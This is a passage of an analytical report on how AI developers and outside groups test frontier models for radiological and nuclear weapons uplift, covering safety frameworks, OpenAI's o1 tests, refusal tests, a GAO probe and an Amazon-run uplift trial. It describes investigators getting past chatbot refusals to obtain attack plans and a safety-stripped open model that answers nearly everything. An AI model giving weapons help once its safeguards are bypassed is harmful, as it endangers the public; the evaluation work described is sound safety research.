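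Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework each set thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group. xAI's Risk Management Framework also names CBRN weapons, but its tests rely mainly on question sets about biology, chemistry and computer security. Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not radiological or nuclear weapons.

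| Developer and documents | Does it name radiological risk? | Weapons covered by its thresholds or tests | Separate radiological threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, frameworks of 2025 and 2026 | Yes, with nuclear or within CBRN | Biological and chemical | No |
| Anthropic, risk report and system cards of 2026 | Not as a category | Chemical and biological | No |
| Google DeepMind, framework of 2025 | Yes, within CBRN | CBRN as a group | No |
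| Amazon, framework of 2025 | Yes, within CBRN | CBRN as a group | No |
| xAI, framework of 2025 | Yes, within CBRN | Mainly biological and chemical | No |
| Meta, framework of 2025 | No | Chemical and biological | No |

A developer that lists CBRN risk has not necessarily tested for all four types of weapon. Even within the narrower chemical and biological category, companies use tests for one type of weapon to assess risk from the other. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran no dedicated red teaming on chemical weapons. It reasoned that the model was no more capable than an earlier one on biological tests and an organic chemistry test, so the earlier findings on chemical risk still set an upper limit.

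That shortcut is defensible when the skills overlap, and Anthropic at least had a chemistry test to support it. It would be much harder to defend if a company used nuclear tests to judge radiological risk, because the two require different knowledge. This problem already arises in practice, since OpenAI has published scores on question sets that cover radiological and nuclear knowledge together.

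### The case for one assignment

It makes sense for the same people to evaluate both risks. Physicists who understand radiation can contribute to either assessment, and NNSA has experience with both weapons and radioactive sources. Developers would also rather negotiate access, staff clearances and secure model transfer only once. Secrecy matters for RDDs too, because an outside laboratory without access to threat intelligence could easily focus on the wrong kind of attacker.

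The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also covers nuclear and radiological threats together in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, including attacks on places that process either kind of material. The Forum publishes its findings only after experts have reviewed them, because even discussing the subject might give someone useful information or draw attention to a weapon they had not considered.

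None of these arguments requires a joint result. Suppose that a test has 80 nuclear questions and 20 radiological ones, and that novices with a search engine answer 30 per cent of each correctly. With a model, they still get 30 per cent of the nuclear questions right but 60 per cent of the radiological ones. The combined score rises only from 30 to 36 per cent. If the testers had decided to raise the alarm at a gain of ten points, they would report that nothing much had changed, even though the radiological score had doubled. (The numbers are invented, but any test with mostly nuclear questions would have the same problem.)

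A combined score can also overstate nuclear risk. If a large radiological gain pushed the score over the threshold, a developer might announce that its model had reached a dangerous level of "nuclear and radiological" capability, and the public would probably notice only the word "nuclear." The company might then restrict answers to harmless questions about reactor physics but not the radiological answers that raised the score.

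Joint assignment also makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. NNSA has good reason to keep its nuclear results secret, since even a list of the questions a model got wrong could reveal which answers are right. Much of a radiological assessment would not raise that problem, but if both sets of results are classified together, neither is likely to be published. The Forum's worry about drawing attention to a weapon does apply here, because an announcement that a particular model helps with dirty bombs would interest people who want to build one. That is a good reason to withhold questions and answers, and perhaps to delay a bad result until the developer has fixed the problem, but a poor reason to withhold whether anyone ran a radiological test.

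## Question sets, expert probing and refusal tests

OpenAI published radiological and nuclear test results in December 2024 in the system card for o1, an early model that reasoned step by step before answering. Far more capable models have since replaced o1, so its scores are outdated, but developers still use the same kinds of test. These tests can measure what a model knows, whether it will answer, or how much a person gains from the answer. Only the last is uplift, but people often treat a high knowledge score or a low refusal rate as if it were uplift too.

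### OpenAI's tests of o1

OpenAI (2024) used expert probing, in which specialists question a model freely and judge how far its answers would help an attacker. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects talked to a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They rated each conversation on OpenAI's four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Of the 42 conversations, 32 ended up as Low and 10 as Medium. (OpenAI also rated o1 Medium for chemical and biological weapons, because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one.)

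Four of the 42 conversations were first rated High, and the specialists who reviewed them lowered all four ratings. OpenAI describes such reviews only for ratings of High and above. If there were no other checks, the process could correct a specialist who overestimated the risk but not one who missed something. The four changes also show that specialists can disagree about the same conversation, so the split between 32 and 10 is less certain than it looks.

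Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote two multiple-choice tests for OpenAI. The first has 222 nuclear engineering questions, which cover RDDs and the theft of radioactive material as well as reactor physics and weapon design. The released version of o1 did 20 per cent better on it than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The second has 87 harder questions that require calculations, connections between fields and tacit knowledge. The released o1 answered 70 per cent correctly.

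OpenAI says the 87 questions fall into nine topics, but it lists ten. Five are radiological: one on exposure to radiation, one on the design of dispersal devices, and three on obtaining radioactive material. Two concern nuclear explosives and cover enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices. The other three are sabotage of nuclear power plants, sabotage of other nuclear or radiological sites, and evasion of detectors. Judging by the topics, the test leans towards radiological weapons, although OpenAI does not say how many questions each topic has.

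OpenAI reported no separate score for the radiological questions. If they made up half the set, o1's combined score of 70 per cent could reflect 90 per cent on the radiological questions and 50 per cent on the rest, or the reverse. A separate score, based on about 43 questions, would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, but it would have distinguished these two cases. The 42 conversations have the same problem, since OpenAI did not report how many concerned each kind of weapon.

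OpenAI also gives no human score for the radiological and nuclear test, so o1's 70 per cent could mean that it matched specialists or that it fell well short of them. OpenAI does give human scores for a similar test of tacit knowledge about biological threats, on which the median expert scored 57 per cent and a consensus of experts scored 80 per cent. On the radiological and nuclear test, o1 did improve on GPT-4o, which scored significantly lower.

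Refusal training changed how o1 responded to requests for help, with no visible effect on what it knew. Scores on the 87-question test were about the same before and after OpenAI added its safeguards. The released version refused every prompt that the specialists had rated Medium or High, but it still answered multiple-choice questions about the same subjects.

OpenAI concluded that the released o1 "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons" and rated it Low. This conclusion depends partly on the model's refusals, since specialists rated nearly a quarter of the conversations with the unrestricted version Medium. Someone who got past the safeguards would have been using a model closer to that version.

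OpenAI also cautioned that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. This limitation is much more serious for nuclear explosives than for RDDs, so OpenAI could have stated its radiological conclusion with more confidence than its nuclear one. Instead, it stated a single conclusion for both, and four months later it moved both into a research category.

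### Google DeepMind's assessments

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) at least partly separates the two weapons. Its experts designed attack scenarios and divided them into stages, each with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide. They then tried to get answers from Gemini 3 Pro that would take an attacker with low to medium resources beyond that summary.

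They found minimal uplift in all four CBRN domains. In the radiological domain, as in the chemical and biological ones, the model mainly saved time by quickly bringing together public information. Its answers lacked practical detail or got sequences of steps wrong. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and specific enough to act on, but they added little to what was already on the web.

The radiological answers were not the more accurate and practical ones, even though more of the relevant knowledge is public. Google DeepMind does not describe the scenarios, so the difference may only reflect what the experts asked. Still, the finding shows that one team can test a model on both weapons and report different strengths and weaknesses for each, which a combined score would have hidden.

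Outside specialists also tested the model, but Google DeepMind reports their radiological and nuclear results together. The specialists rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels, and judged its answers too incomplete and impractical to provide significant uplift. Google DeepMind considers this consistent with its own finding of minimal uplift. The two ratings are compatible if "moderate" describes how much useful information the model can give an attacker and "minimal" describes how much that adds to what he could find elsewhere.

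Comparing the model with the web is clearly better than checking only whether its answers are correct. However, the baseline was an expert's summary of what the web contains, and a beginner with a search engine may find only part of that or misunderstand it. The comparison therefore understates how much the model would help a beginner. The experts' skill at questioning the model has the opposite effect, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Only testing beginners would show which effect is larger.

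In the chemical and biological tests, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained people but was of minimal use to people with less training, who would sometimes have done better without it. The same may not hold for radiological questions, but the finding is a reason not to assume that an answer that impresses a specialist would help a novice.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for concern only if its uplift would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore help considerably with an RDD and still stay below the threshold, depending on how the company values contamination and economic loss. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the company's early warning for CBRN weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but by then Google DeepMind had revised its method to give more weight to real-world harm, so the absence of a warning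 is not evidence that the newer model had less knowledge of CBRN weapons. The company kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

Less detail is available on Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Google ran its frontier safety tests but published only a quick summary, which reported no new warnings. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, reports safety results consistent with those for Gemini 3 Pro. These results come from automated tests of general safety, without human evaluation or red teaming, so they can't be used to update the 2025 radiological finding.

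### How a high score can come with no uplift

Google DeepMind says the knowledge multiple-choice tests measure is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It treats a low score as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret.

Suppose that a test on radiation protection has two parts with 100 questions each. Part A asks for facts that appear in any training manual. Part B describes a safety officer's reasoning and asks what is wrong with it, so a beginner does not know what to look up. The scores are invented:

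| | Model alone | Beginner with a search engine | Beginner with a search engine and the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 95 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Part B | 60 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The beginner gains nothing from the model on Part A, where it scores 95 per cent, because his search engine already leads him to the manuals. On Part B the model scores only 60 per cent, but it more than doubles his score because he does so badly without it. A developer that tested only the model would have just the first column, and would find Part A more worrying. A score such as o1's 70 per cent belongs in that column, and the other columns are missing.

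Multiple-choice questions require a model only to recognise the right answer, which is easier than producing it, and a person who wants help with a plan does not supply the options. For its biological tests of o1, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures so that the model had to write its own answers, and called the new version harder and more realistic. It kept the radiological and nuclear tests multiple-choice.

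Even the 30 extra points on Part B would not give the beginner any radioactive material. Three of OpenAI's topics concern obtaining it, but a correct answer to a question about acquisition does not show that anybody could carry out the step, or that the police would fail to notice. The Frontier Model Forum is worried about help with obtaining nuclear material. Such help would involve planning and adapting to setbacks over weeks or months, which separate questions with fixed answers cannot test.

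An unclassified test can cover much more of what an attacker would need to know about RDDs than about nuclear weapon design. But the attacker is also more likely to be able to find correct radiological answers without the model, so a developer has an even greater need for a baseline before drawing conclusions about uplift.

Question sets are still worth using because they are cheap and a developer can give every new model the same questions. A jump in the radiological score from one model to the next is a good reason to run a slower, more expensive test with people. A very low score is reassuring, since a model that gets most of the basics wrong is unlikely to correct a user's mistakes.

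### Tests of whether a model will answer

In a refusal test, evaluators ask a model for dangerous help and record whether it provides any. The result depends on the model's tendency to refuse as well as its knowledge. A model may refuse because its developer trained it to, even when it could answer correctly, or it may comply and give a wrong answer. Two organisations published prominent tests of this kind in 2026, and neither reported a separate radiological result.

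*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a 1 July press release from the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, describes a test of 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts. Each prompt got a single reply, with no follow-up. The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave what the organisation calls "usable uplift", meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds.

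Tech Against Terrorism compared the model's answer with search results, but nobody tried to use either, so it measured uplift in a narrower sense than a comparison between people would. It calls its figures a conservative floor because the prompts were single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 types of misuse on its list. A person who asked follow-up questions might get more help.

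According to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*, the almost 2,400 prompts included requests about radiological weapons. Neither LBC nor the press release gives a refusal rate for these requests. The overall rate is a poor substitute, because the models refused about 80 per cent of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning improvised chemical weapons. Compliance with requests for the same technical content also varied from 17 to 42 per cent depending on how the tester framed them.

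LBC also reports safety scores out of 100 for the four best-known chatbots: 98 for Claude, 90 for Gemini, 86 for ChatGPT and 83 for Grok. The researchers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer settings for the others, so the scores are not directly comparable. Even in a fair comparison, Claude's score would measure how reliably it refused, not how much it knew about radiation.

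In October the same organisation reported a larger test. It put 627 requests to 134 models, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Eighty-one models gave at least one complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed, which matches the 81. The share of models described as unsafe could therefore be 60 per cent or nearly all, depending on whether partial help counts.

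A model failed if it gave even one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject. A model that gave such an answer to only one request in a thousand would have almost an even chance of failing over 627 requests. This strictness is defensible because an attacker can also ask many times and may need only one good answer. But a failing grade alone does not show how often a model helps or which weapons it helps with. According to CBS News, the test also records only whether a model supplies the requested content, not whether anybody could use it.

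The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that had earlier bought radioactive material undercover, ran the other set of tests. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026), and released its report on 18 November. The GAO ran one test on each chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Two tests involved a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device, and two involved an attack on the electricity grid.

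MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four chatbots at first refused or resisted in some way, but investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. None of them involved radioactive material. Although a dirty bomb contains a conventional explosive, the explosive results provide no evidence about its radiological part. GAO has investigated the supply of radioactive material and the behaviour of chatbots separately.

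It is also unclear how much the chatbots contributed. The investigators added information from outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI objected that GAO did not consistently separate this from what ChatGPT provided. Anthropic questioned whether AI had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. GAO's four tests showed that the safeguards could fail, but they had no comparison group and did not measure uplift.

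Results like these can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI says it later tested its newer GPT-6 Astra model on the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and that the model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GAO's report includes no outside confirmation of this, but it is plausible because a developer can change how a model responds without removing the underlying information.

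With open-weight models, that kind of change can also lower the score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 97 on Tech Against Terrorism's October test. A copy without its safety training scored about 3, according to CBS News. Removing the safeguards presumably added no knowledge of weapons, so the 94-point difference reflects only willingness to answer. The score of 97 is a poor guide to how much the modified copy could help an attacker, which depends on what the model knows and how much the attacker could have done without it.

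## The 2026 controlled trial across four weapon types

In a trial published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues measured uplift directly by asking 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an AI model and some with only an internet search engine. The model produced material uplift only in the radiological plans. Uplift counted as material if it was statistically significant and exceeded a size fixed in advance.

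This is the main evidence against the common expectation that AI adds little to the radiological threat, and it comes from an unusually large trial, with 527 participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials, and the studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. According to Gupta and colleagues, the evidence on biological uplift from an earlier Amazon model, evaluated by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), came from three experts who scored 120 prompts. But the 527 participants were divided among four weapon types, and the radiological part was the smallest, with 120 people.

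### How the trial worked

Researchers at Amazon ran the trial with Nemesys Insights, an outside firm. They do not name the model, which was unreleased at the time. It was presumably Amazon's own, because they later changed its core training.

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people through professors, student mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and the researchers checked each one by hand. To join the radiological part, people had to have completed at least one college-level course that touched on radiation. They could be partway through a physics degree but could not have finished it. The researchers excluded people with no scientific training because they could not act on a model's advice, and people with more training because they would not need it.

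Each participant received a character to play, a type of weapon, a target, a fixed budget and a goal. In the radiological part, the goal was to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation. The participant then planned the remaining stages of the threat chain, which is the sequence of stages an attacker must complete. There were three groups:

- The internet-only group (42 people in the radiological part) wrote a plan in a six-hour session with a search engine.
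- The model-from-the-start group (35 people) wrote a plan in a session of the same length with the model.
- The crossover group (43 people) wrote a plan with a search engine, then came back for a four-hour session to revise it with the model.

People with access to the model used it heavily, averaging about 19 separate conversations each. It is unclear whether they could also search the web. Gupta and colleagues write that the other participants received internet access "instead", which suggests that the people with the model could not. If so, the trial compared the model alone against web search alone, and it may have understated the uplift because a real attacker would have both.

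Two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan, and more graders joined if the scores were far apart. The technical experts judged the science. The operational experts, who knew about terrorism or policing, judged questions such as whether the police would stop the plot. None of the graders knew which plans had come from people with the model. Staff had removed giveaway phrases, but an expert might still have recognised a model's prose, and Gupta and colleagues report no check on whether the graders could guess which plans these were.

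The planners knew whether they had an AI model. Paskov and colleagues list expectancy effects from such knowledge among the threats to this kind of trial, because people who believe they have a powerful tool may try harder and people without one may lose heart. Gupta and colleagues call their trial randomised, but the only assignment method they describe is an attempt to spread experience with AI models evenly across the groups. The groups may still have differed in other ways, such as how much physics they knew.

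The published group sizes add up to 531 people, not 527. The extra four are unexplained but too few to affect the result. The lists of graders contain 46 technical and 32 operational experts, or 78 in all, but Gupta and colleagues give a total of 67. The likely explanation is that the 11 radiological experts and the 11 nuclear ones were the same people, since the two panels "largely coincided". This overlap makes it unlikely that a difference between the radiological and nuclear scores comes from one panel grading more harshly.

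### The rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues measured two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is what the model adds when a person uses it to write a plan from scratch. They estimated it by comparing plans from the group that had the model from the start with all the first-day plans that people wrote without it. In the radiological part, this meant comparing 35 plans with 85. Revisionist uplift is what the model adds when a person uses it to improve a plan already written without it. They estimated this by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with the same people's first attempts.

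Under the trial's rule, the model produces material uplift if at least one metric improves enough in both comparisons. The improvement must be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after correcting for the number of metrics, and equal to at least 10 per cent of the metric's range. That is one point for accuracy and completeness, which the experts scored on 11-point scales, and ten percentage points for their estimate of the likelihood of success.

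The experts scored each plan on many metrics, so the trial had to correct for multiple tests. Testing 20 metrics at the 5 per cent level will produce, on average, one "significant" difference even if the model has no effect. The trial used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each of 20 metrics would have to be significant at the 0.25 per cent level.

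This makes the rule hard to pass. In the nuclear part, 46 people had the model from the start, and 89 plans came from people without it. The paper does not state the standard deviation of the likelihood ratings or how many metrics the correction covers. If we assume 20 percentage points and 20 metrics, the generative comparison would detect a true ten-point increase in the likelihood of success from the model only about two times in five, and the metric would still have to pass the revisionist comparison. A finding of "no material uplift" is therefore weak evidence that the model gave no help, and the reassuring results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons deserve less confidence than the size of the trial suggests.

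The radiological groups were even smaller. On the same assumptions, the plans written with the model would have had to score about 12 points higher for the difference to be significant. When a trial can detect only large differences, those it detects tend to be larger than the true effect, because chance has inflated them enough to reach significance. The radiological uplift may well be real but smaller than the trial estimated.

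Amazon's safety policy sets a higher threshold than material uplift, namely a model that gives expert-level, interactive instruction and would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Gupta and colleagues therefore added three tests. Experts had to rate at least 10 per cent of the model's instruction as equivalent to an expert's, at least 70 per cent of the plans had to draw on technical instruction from the model, and the experts' estimates of success had to exceed a pass mark based on past plots. A model crosses the threshold for a type of weapon only if it passes all three tests and meets the rule for material uplift.

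### Results

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert-level ratings (pass mark 10%) | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Plans that drew on technical instruction (pass mark 70%) | 97.8% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Judged likelihood of delivery | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Pass mark for delivery | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |
| Judged likelihood of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | Not rated |
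| Pass mark for mass casualties | 3% | 4% | 2% | None |

Only the radiological part passed every test. Of the other three, the chemical part came closest. Its revised plans improved on some operational metrics, approaching the threshold for material uplift, but the experts saw no improvement in the science.

The model taught chemistry about as well as it taught radiation science, with 69 and 68 per cent of ratings at expert level or above, yet only the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. Evidently, good instruction does not measurably improve a plan when the planner can get much the same help elsewhere or when the instruction does not address the hard part. Gupta and colleagues similarly call expert-level instruction a baseline capability that does not distinguish one kind of weapon from another.

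The test of whether the model gave technical instruction is nearly useless for comparing weapons. A program checked for at least one reply containing both a word typical of instructions, such as "steps", and a scientific or technical word, such as "gram", so a harmless reply such as a cake recipe would pass. All four weapon types scored between 96 and 98 per cent, so this test could not have affected the outcome.

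### Which metric passed

Gupta and colleagues do not name the radiological metric that met the rule in their written results, although a colour-coded chart covers all the metrics. The omission matters because the rule requires both generative and revision uplift, and the text emphasises only generative uplift. They report "significant generative uplift" in the radiological technical metrics and say nothing comparable about revisions. Their list of follow-up work gives high priority to finding out why the model provided generative uplift, but does not mention radiological revisions. They also report that the two comparisons produced significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain, which they do not name.

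The paper's descriptions of the radiological result vary in strength. The abstract has "confirmed material uplift", while a table comparing the trial with earlier studies puts the uplift "slightly above" the threshold. Elsewhere it is the "clearest uplift signal", which calls for mitigation and retesting. These descriptions are compatible if a metric narrowly exceeded the threshold, which is probably the safest reading.

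The ratings of whole plans give some idea of where the uplift might lie. For plans written or revised with the model, the experts' average estimates in the radiological part were:

| | Plans written with the model from the start | Plans revised with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of delivery, technical experts | 28% | 17% |
| Likelihood of delivery, operational experts | 21% | 28% |
| Likelihood of mass casualties, technical experts | 26% | 16% |
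| Likelihood of mass casualties, operational experts | 20% | 23% |

The technical experts preferred the plans written with the model from the start, even though the crossover group had spent ten hours on its plans and the other group only six. One possible reason is that people in the crossover group were already committed to their plans and used the model to polish them when they should have started over. The operational experts, however, preferred the crossover group's revised plans.

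The metric that passed could have been a whole-plan rating, such as the technical experts' estimate of delivery. Given these figures, a ten-point gain on that estimate in both comparisons would require the 85 plans written without the model to average 18 per cent or less, and the crossover group's first attempts to average 7 per cent or less. That could have happened, but the text and tables give no scores for the plans written without the model. The metric may just as well have been the accuracy or completeness of a single stage.

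Requiring a result to pass both comparisons also protects less against chance than two independent comparisons would, because the two share control data. The crossover group's first-day plans make up the entire control in the revisionist comparison and about half of it in the generative one (43 of 85). If those 43 people happened to write unusually poor plans, both comparisons would exaggerate the model's contribution.

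The revisionist comparison also lacks a control group that returned on the second day to revise its plans with only a search engine. Most people can improve a first draft if they have a night to think about it and four more hours to work on it, and the trial cannot separate that improvement from what the model added. The generative comparison avoids this problem because both groups had a single session of the same length. The radiological result is clearest in this better-designed comparison. Without the revisionist evidence, the radiological result would no longer meet Gupta and colleagues' definition of material uplift, but there would still be a significant difference in technical quality between people with a model and people with a search engine.

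### What the likelihood estimates can show

The experts' estimates of success are likely to attract the most attention, but they are the least informative about AI. The experts judged the radiological plans 23 per cent likely to result in delivery of the weapon, against a pass mark of 7 per cent, and 21 per cent likely to cause mass casualties, against 2 per cent.

The pass marks do not involve a control group. They are the shares of past plots that ended in use or might have ended in mass casualties, and the trial compares them with experts' guesses about how likely plans written with the model's help are to succeed. If the same experts judged the internet-only plans 20 per cent likely to succeed, those plans would have passed too, and it would be hard to attribute the result to the model.

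The pass marks also differ so much between weapons that they largely determine which plans pass. The radiological plans were judged 23 per cent likely to succeed, and passed because only 7 per cent of recorded radiological plots led to use. The chemical plans were judged half as likely to succeed, but they would have failed even at twice the radiological figure, because the chemical pass mark is 55 per cent. If Gupta and colleagues had used the radiological pass mark throughout, the plans for all four weapons would have reached it. A model is therefore easier to declare dangerous when people have failed more often with the weapon in the past.

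The plausible range for the true rate ends at about 19.5 per cent, below the 23 per cent estimate, so uncertainty about the 7 per cent matters less than whether an expert's estimate and a historical frequency measure the same thing. The historical figure includes plots that the police stopped. Experts consider the police separately at each stage, but the grading instructions do not specify whether the estimate for the whole plan should allow for police intervention.

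The technical experts' estimates may be too high. By their averages, a radiological plan that delivered the weapon would cause mass casualties about nine times in ten. None of the three recorded radiological attacks did so. Recorded chemical attacks are far more numerous, and about one in twenty caused 100 or more casualties. Participants in the trial were aiming for mass casualties and many past attackers were not, which explains some of the gap but surely not all.

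The wording of the goal may explain more. The experts were instructed to judge whether a plan would achieve roughly the consequences described in its scenario, which in the radiological case meant exposing 100 people to dangerous radiation. But the pass mark is based on attacks with 100 or more casualties. Exposure is easier to achieve than injury, and in most consequence studies a radiological device is expected to expose many people but make few of them ill. An estimate of 21 per cent would therefore be much less surprising for exposure than for casualties.

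### Stages, materials and the gap between plan and attack

The experts graded each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. Gupta and colleagues had a good reason for this, since an early mistake would otherwise have lowered every later score and hidden any help the model gave with those stages. But the later scores therefore don't reflect the difficulty of obtaining radioactive material, which specialists consider the most important obstacle. If the metric that passed belongs to one of those later stages, it shows that the model helps people who already have the material.

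The difficulty of obtaining radioactive material affects the estimates for the resource acquisition stage and for the whole plan. The whole-plan estimates are hard to reconcile with the view that material is a serious bottleneck. If each of the four stages that participants had to plan had the same chance of success, an overall chance of 23 per cent would require about 69 per cent at every stage, including the acquisition of radioactive material by a lone beginner on a small budget. The experts may believe that acquisition is that easy, but more likely they did not multiply the stages together, because people often overestimate the chance that a series of steps will all succeed.

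Nobody could be allowed to carry out the plans, so every score is an expert's prediction, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge as the trial's most fundamental limitation. Research in biology, where volunteers can safely practise some of the relevant skills, suggests that written results can differ widely from practical ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI models scored 28 per cent on a written test of virology troubleshooting, above the 22 per cent that leading experts averaged. But when the non-profit Active Site set 153 near-beginners to work in a laboratory, the models did not significantly improve their performance. Four people with a model completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. The models often gave plausible but wrong answers.

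The laboratory evidence is mixed. Gupta and colleagues note that the same trial found a modest benefit at intermediate steps. They also describe a trend in favour of the model in a pilot study by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, though with five people in each group it could show little. It is also unclear how well results from biology apply to radiological weapons. A beginner with good instructions can still fail at a laboratory procedure for lack of manual skill. If manual skill matters less with a radiological device, a better plan would do more to improve the chance of success, and the supply of material would matter more.

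The participants were also not attackers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, point out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they must decide which of their characteristics to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues chose to reproduce technical education, and gave participants a written character to supply the motive. Their radiological recruits had all passed a course that touched on radiation, which probably makes them better qualified than most of the people in the databases of past plots. They could presumably make better use of the model's answers than a typical plotter, but they also needed them less, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Participants had a single day to write a plan, whereas a real plotter might have months. Extra time could either narrow or widen the gap between plotters with and without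 a model.

### Why the nuclear result is not a fair comparison

In the nuclear part of the trial, participants played a smuggler who had to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon and move it across a border. Nobody planned to build or use a nuclear explosive. The experts rated the chance of delivering the material, and they did not estimate casualties because the scenario ended before anyone could be hurt. The trial therefore cannot show that AI helps with radiological devices but not with nuclear explosives.

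The smuggling scenario is a sensible choice. Gupta and colleagues regard illicit acquisition and smuggling as the main nuclear risk from people without expertise, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends studying nuclear material rather than weapon design. But smuggling depends mostly on contacts, concealment and nerve. It involves little science for a model to explain, and the radiological uplift appeared in the scientific and technical metrics. This may also explain why only 26 per cent of the nuclear ratings reached expert level, compared with 68 per cent for radiological plans, even though mostly the same experts graded both.

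The nuclear part also had no minimum level of education, so it could include people whom the researchers would have excluded from the radiological part as unable to act on a model's advice. The smuggler had ten times the budget of the radiological attacker. A difference in uplift between the two parts could come from the weapon, the task, the participants or the budget, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

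In the nuclear part of the trial, the model did not materially improve a beginner's plan for smuggling fissile material, though the rule could have missed a moderate effect. This result is consistent with the view that nuclear material is hard to obtain and that advice does not make it much easier. It provides no evidence about whether a model could help with weapon design once someone has the material.

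### The retest and Amazon's part in the trial

After the trial, Amazon added examples of the problem to the model's core training and updated the system that screens its conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that follow-up testing with the same framework "confirmed that the mitigated model no longer exceeded the pre-specified thresholds". They do not say how many people took part in the retest, how those people scored or which thresholds the model had fallen below.

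The number of people matters because a result counts only if it is statistically significant. A small retest could therefore find no material uplift, and so show safety under the rule, even if nothing had changed. On the assumptions used earlier, a retest with 15 people in each group would need a difference of about 22 points in the generative comparison. The significance requirement also makes it hard for the first trial to show danger. Amazon may have repeated the trial in full, but that would have been a large undertaking, and the paper would probably have described it.

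Even a full-sized retest would have measured the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI's tests of o1 showed that training a model to refuse can change its answers to dangerous requests while leaving its knowledge almost intact. The retest is reassuring about people who use the product as Amazon offers it, but it shows little about someone who gets past the safeguards.

Seven of the paper's eleven authors worked at Amazon during the research, and the other four belonged to Nemesys Insights. Amazon would have preferred to find no uplift, which makes the finding of radiological uplift more credible. The same interest is a reason for caution about the results that suited the company, such as the passes for the other three weapon types and the successful retest. The rule is also strict in a way that favours a finding of no uplift. Gupta and colleagues published the rule, the group sizes and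 parts of the grading instructions, so outsiders can identify these problems. Paskov and colleagues note that many such trials stay unpublished or appear without important details.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) describes a study that may be the same trial or a separate one. Nemesys Insights tested Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite with "nearly 800 participants" and also found a meaningful improvement in the scientific and technical parts of radiological plans, and nothing above the threshold for the other three weapons. The two papers share several authors, but the numbers of participants differ, and neither paper refers to the other's study as its own. A second trial would be a valuable replication, but it is safer to count the two as one unless Amazon confirms that they were separate.

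Krishna and colleagues conclude that Nova 2.0 Lite "remains below the overall CBRN threshold", despite the radiological finding. It is unclear what "overall" means. Amazon's policy refers to a model that would enable a non-expert to produce and deploy "a CBRN weapon", and on a plain reading one kind of weapon is enough. If the company instead required uplift across several kinds, a model could help a great deal with radiological devices without crossing the threshold. Amazon added safeguards in response to the finding, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, so the distinction may have made little difference here. It would matter more at a company less inclined to act on a result below its formal threshold.

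### What the trial contradicts, and what it leaves standing

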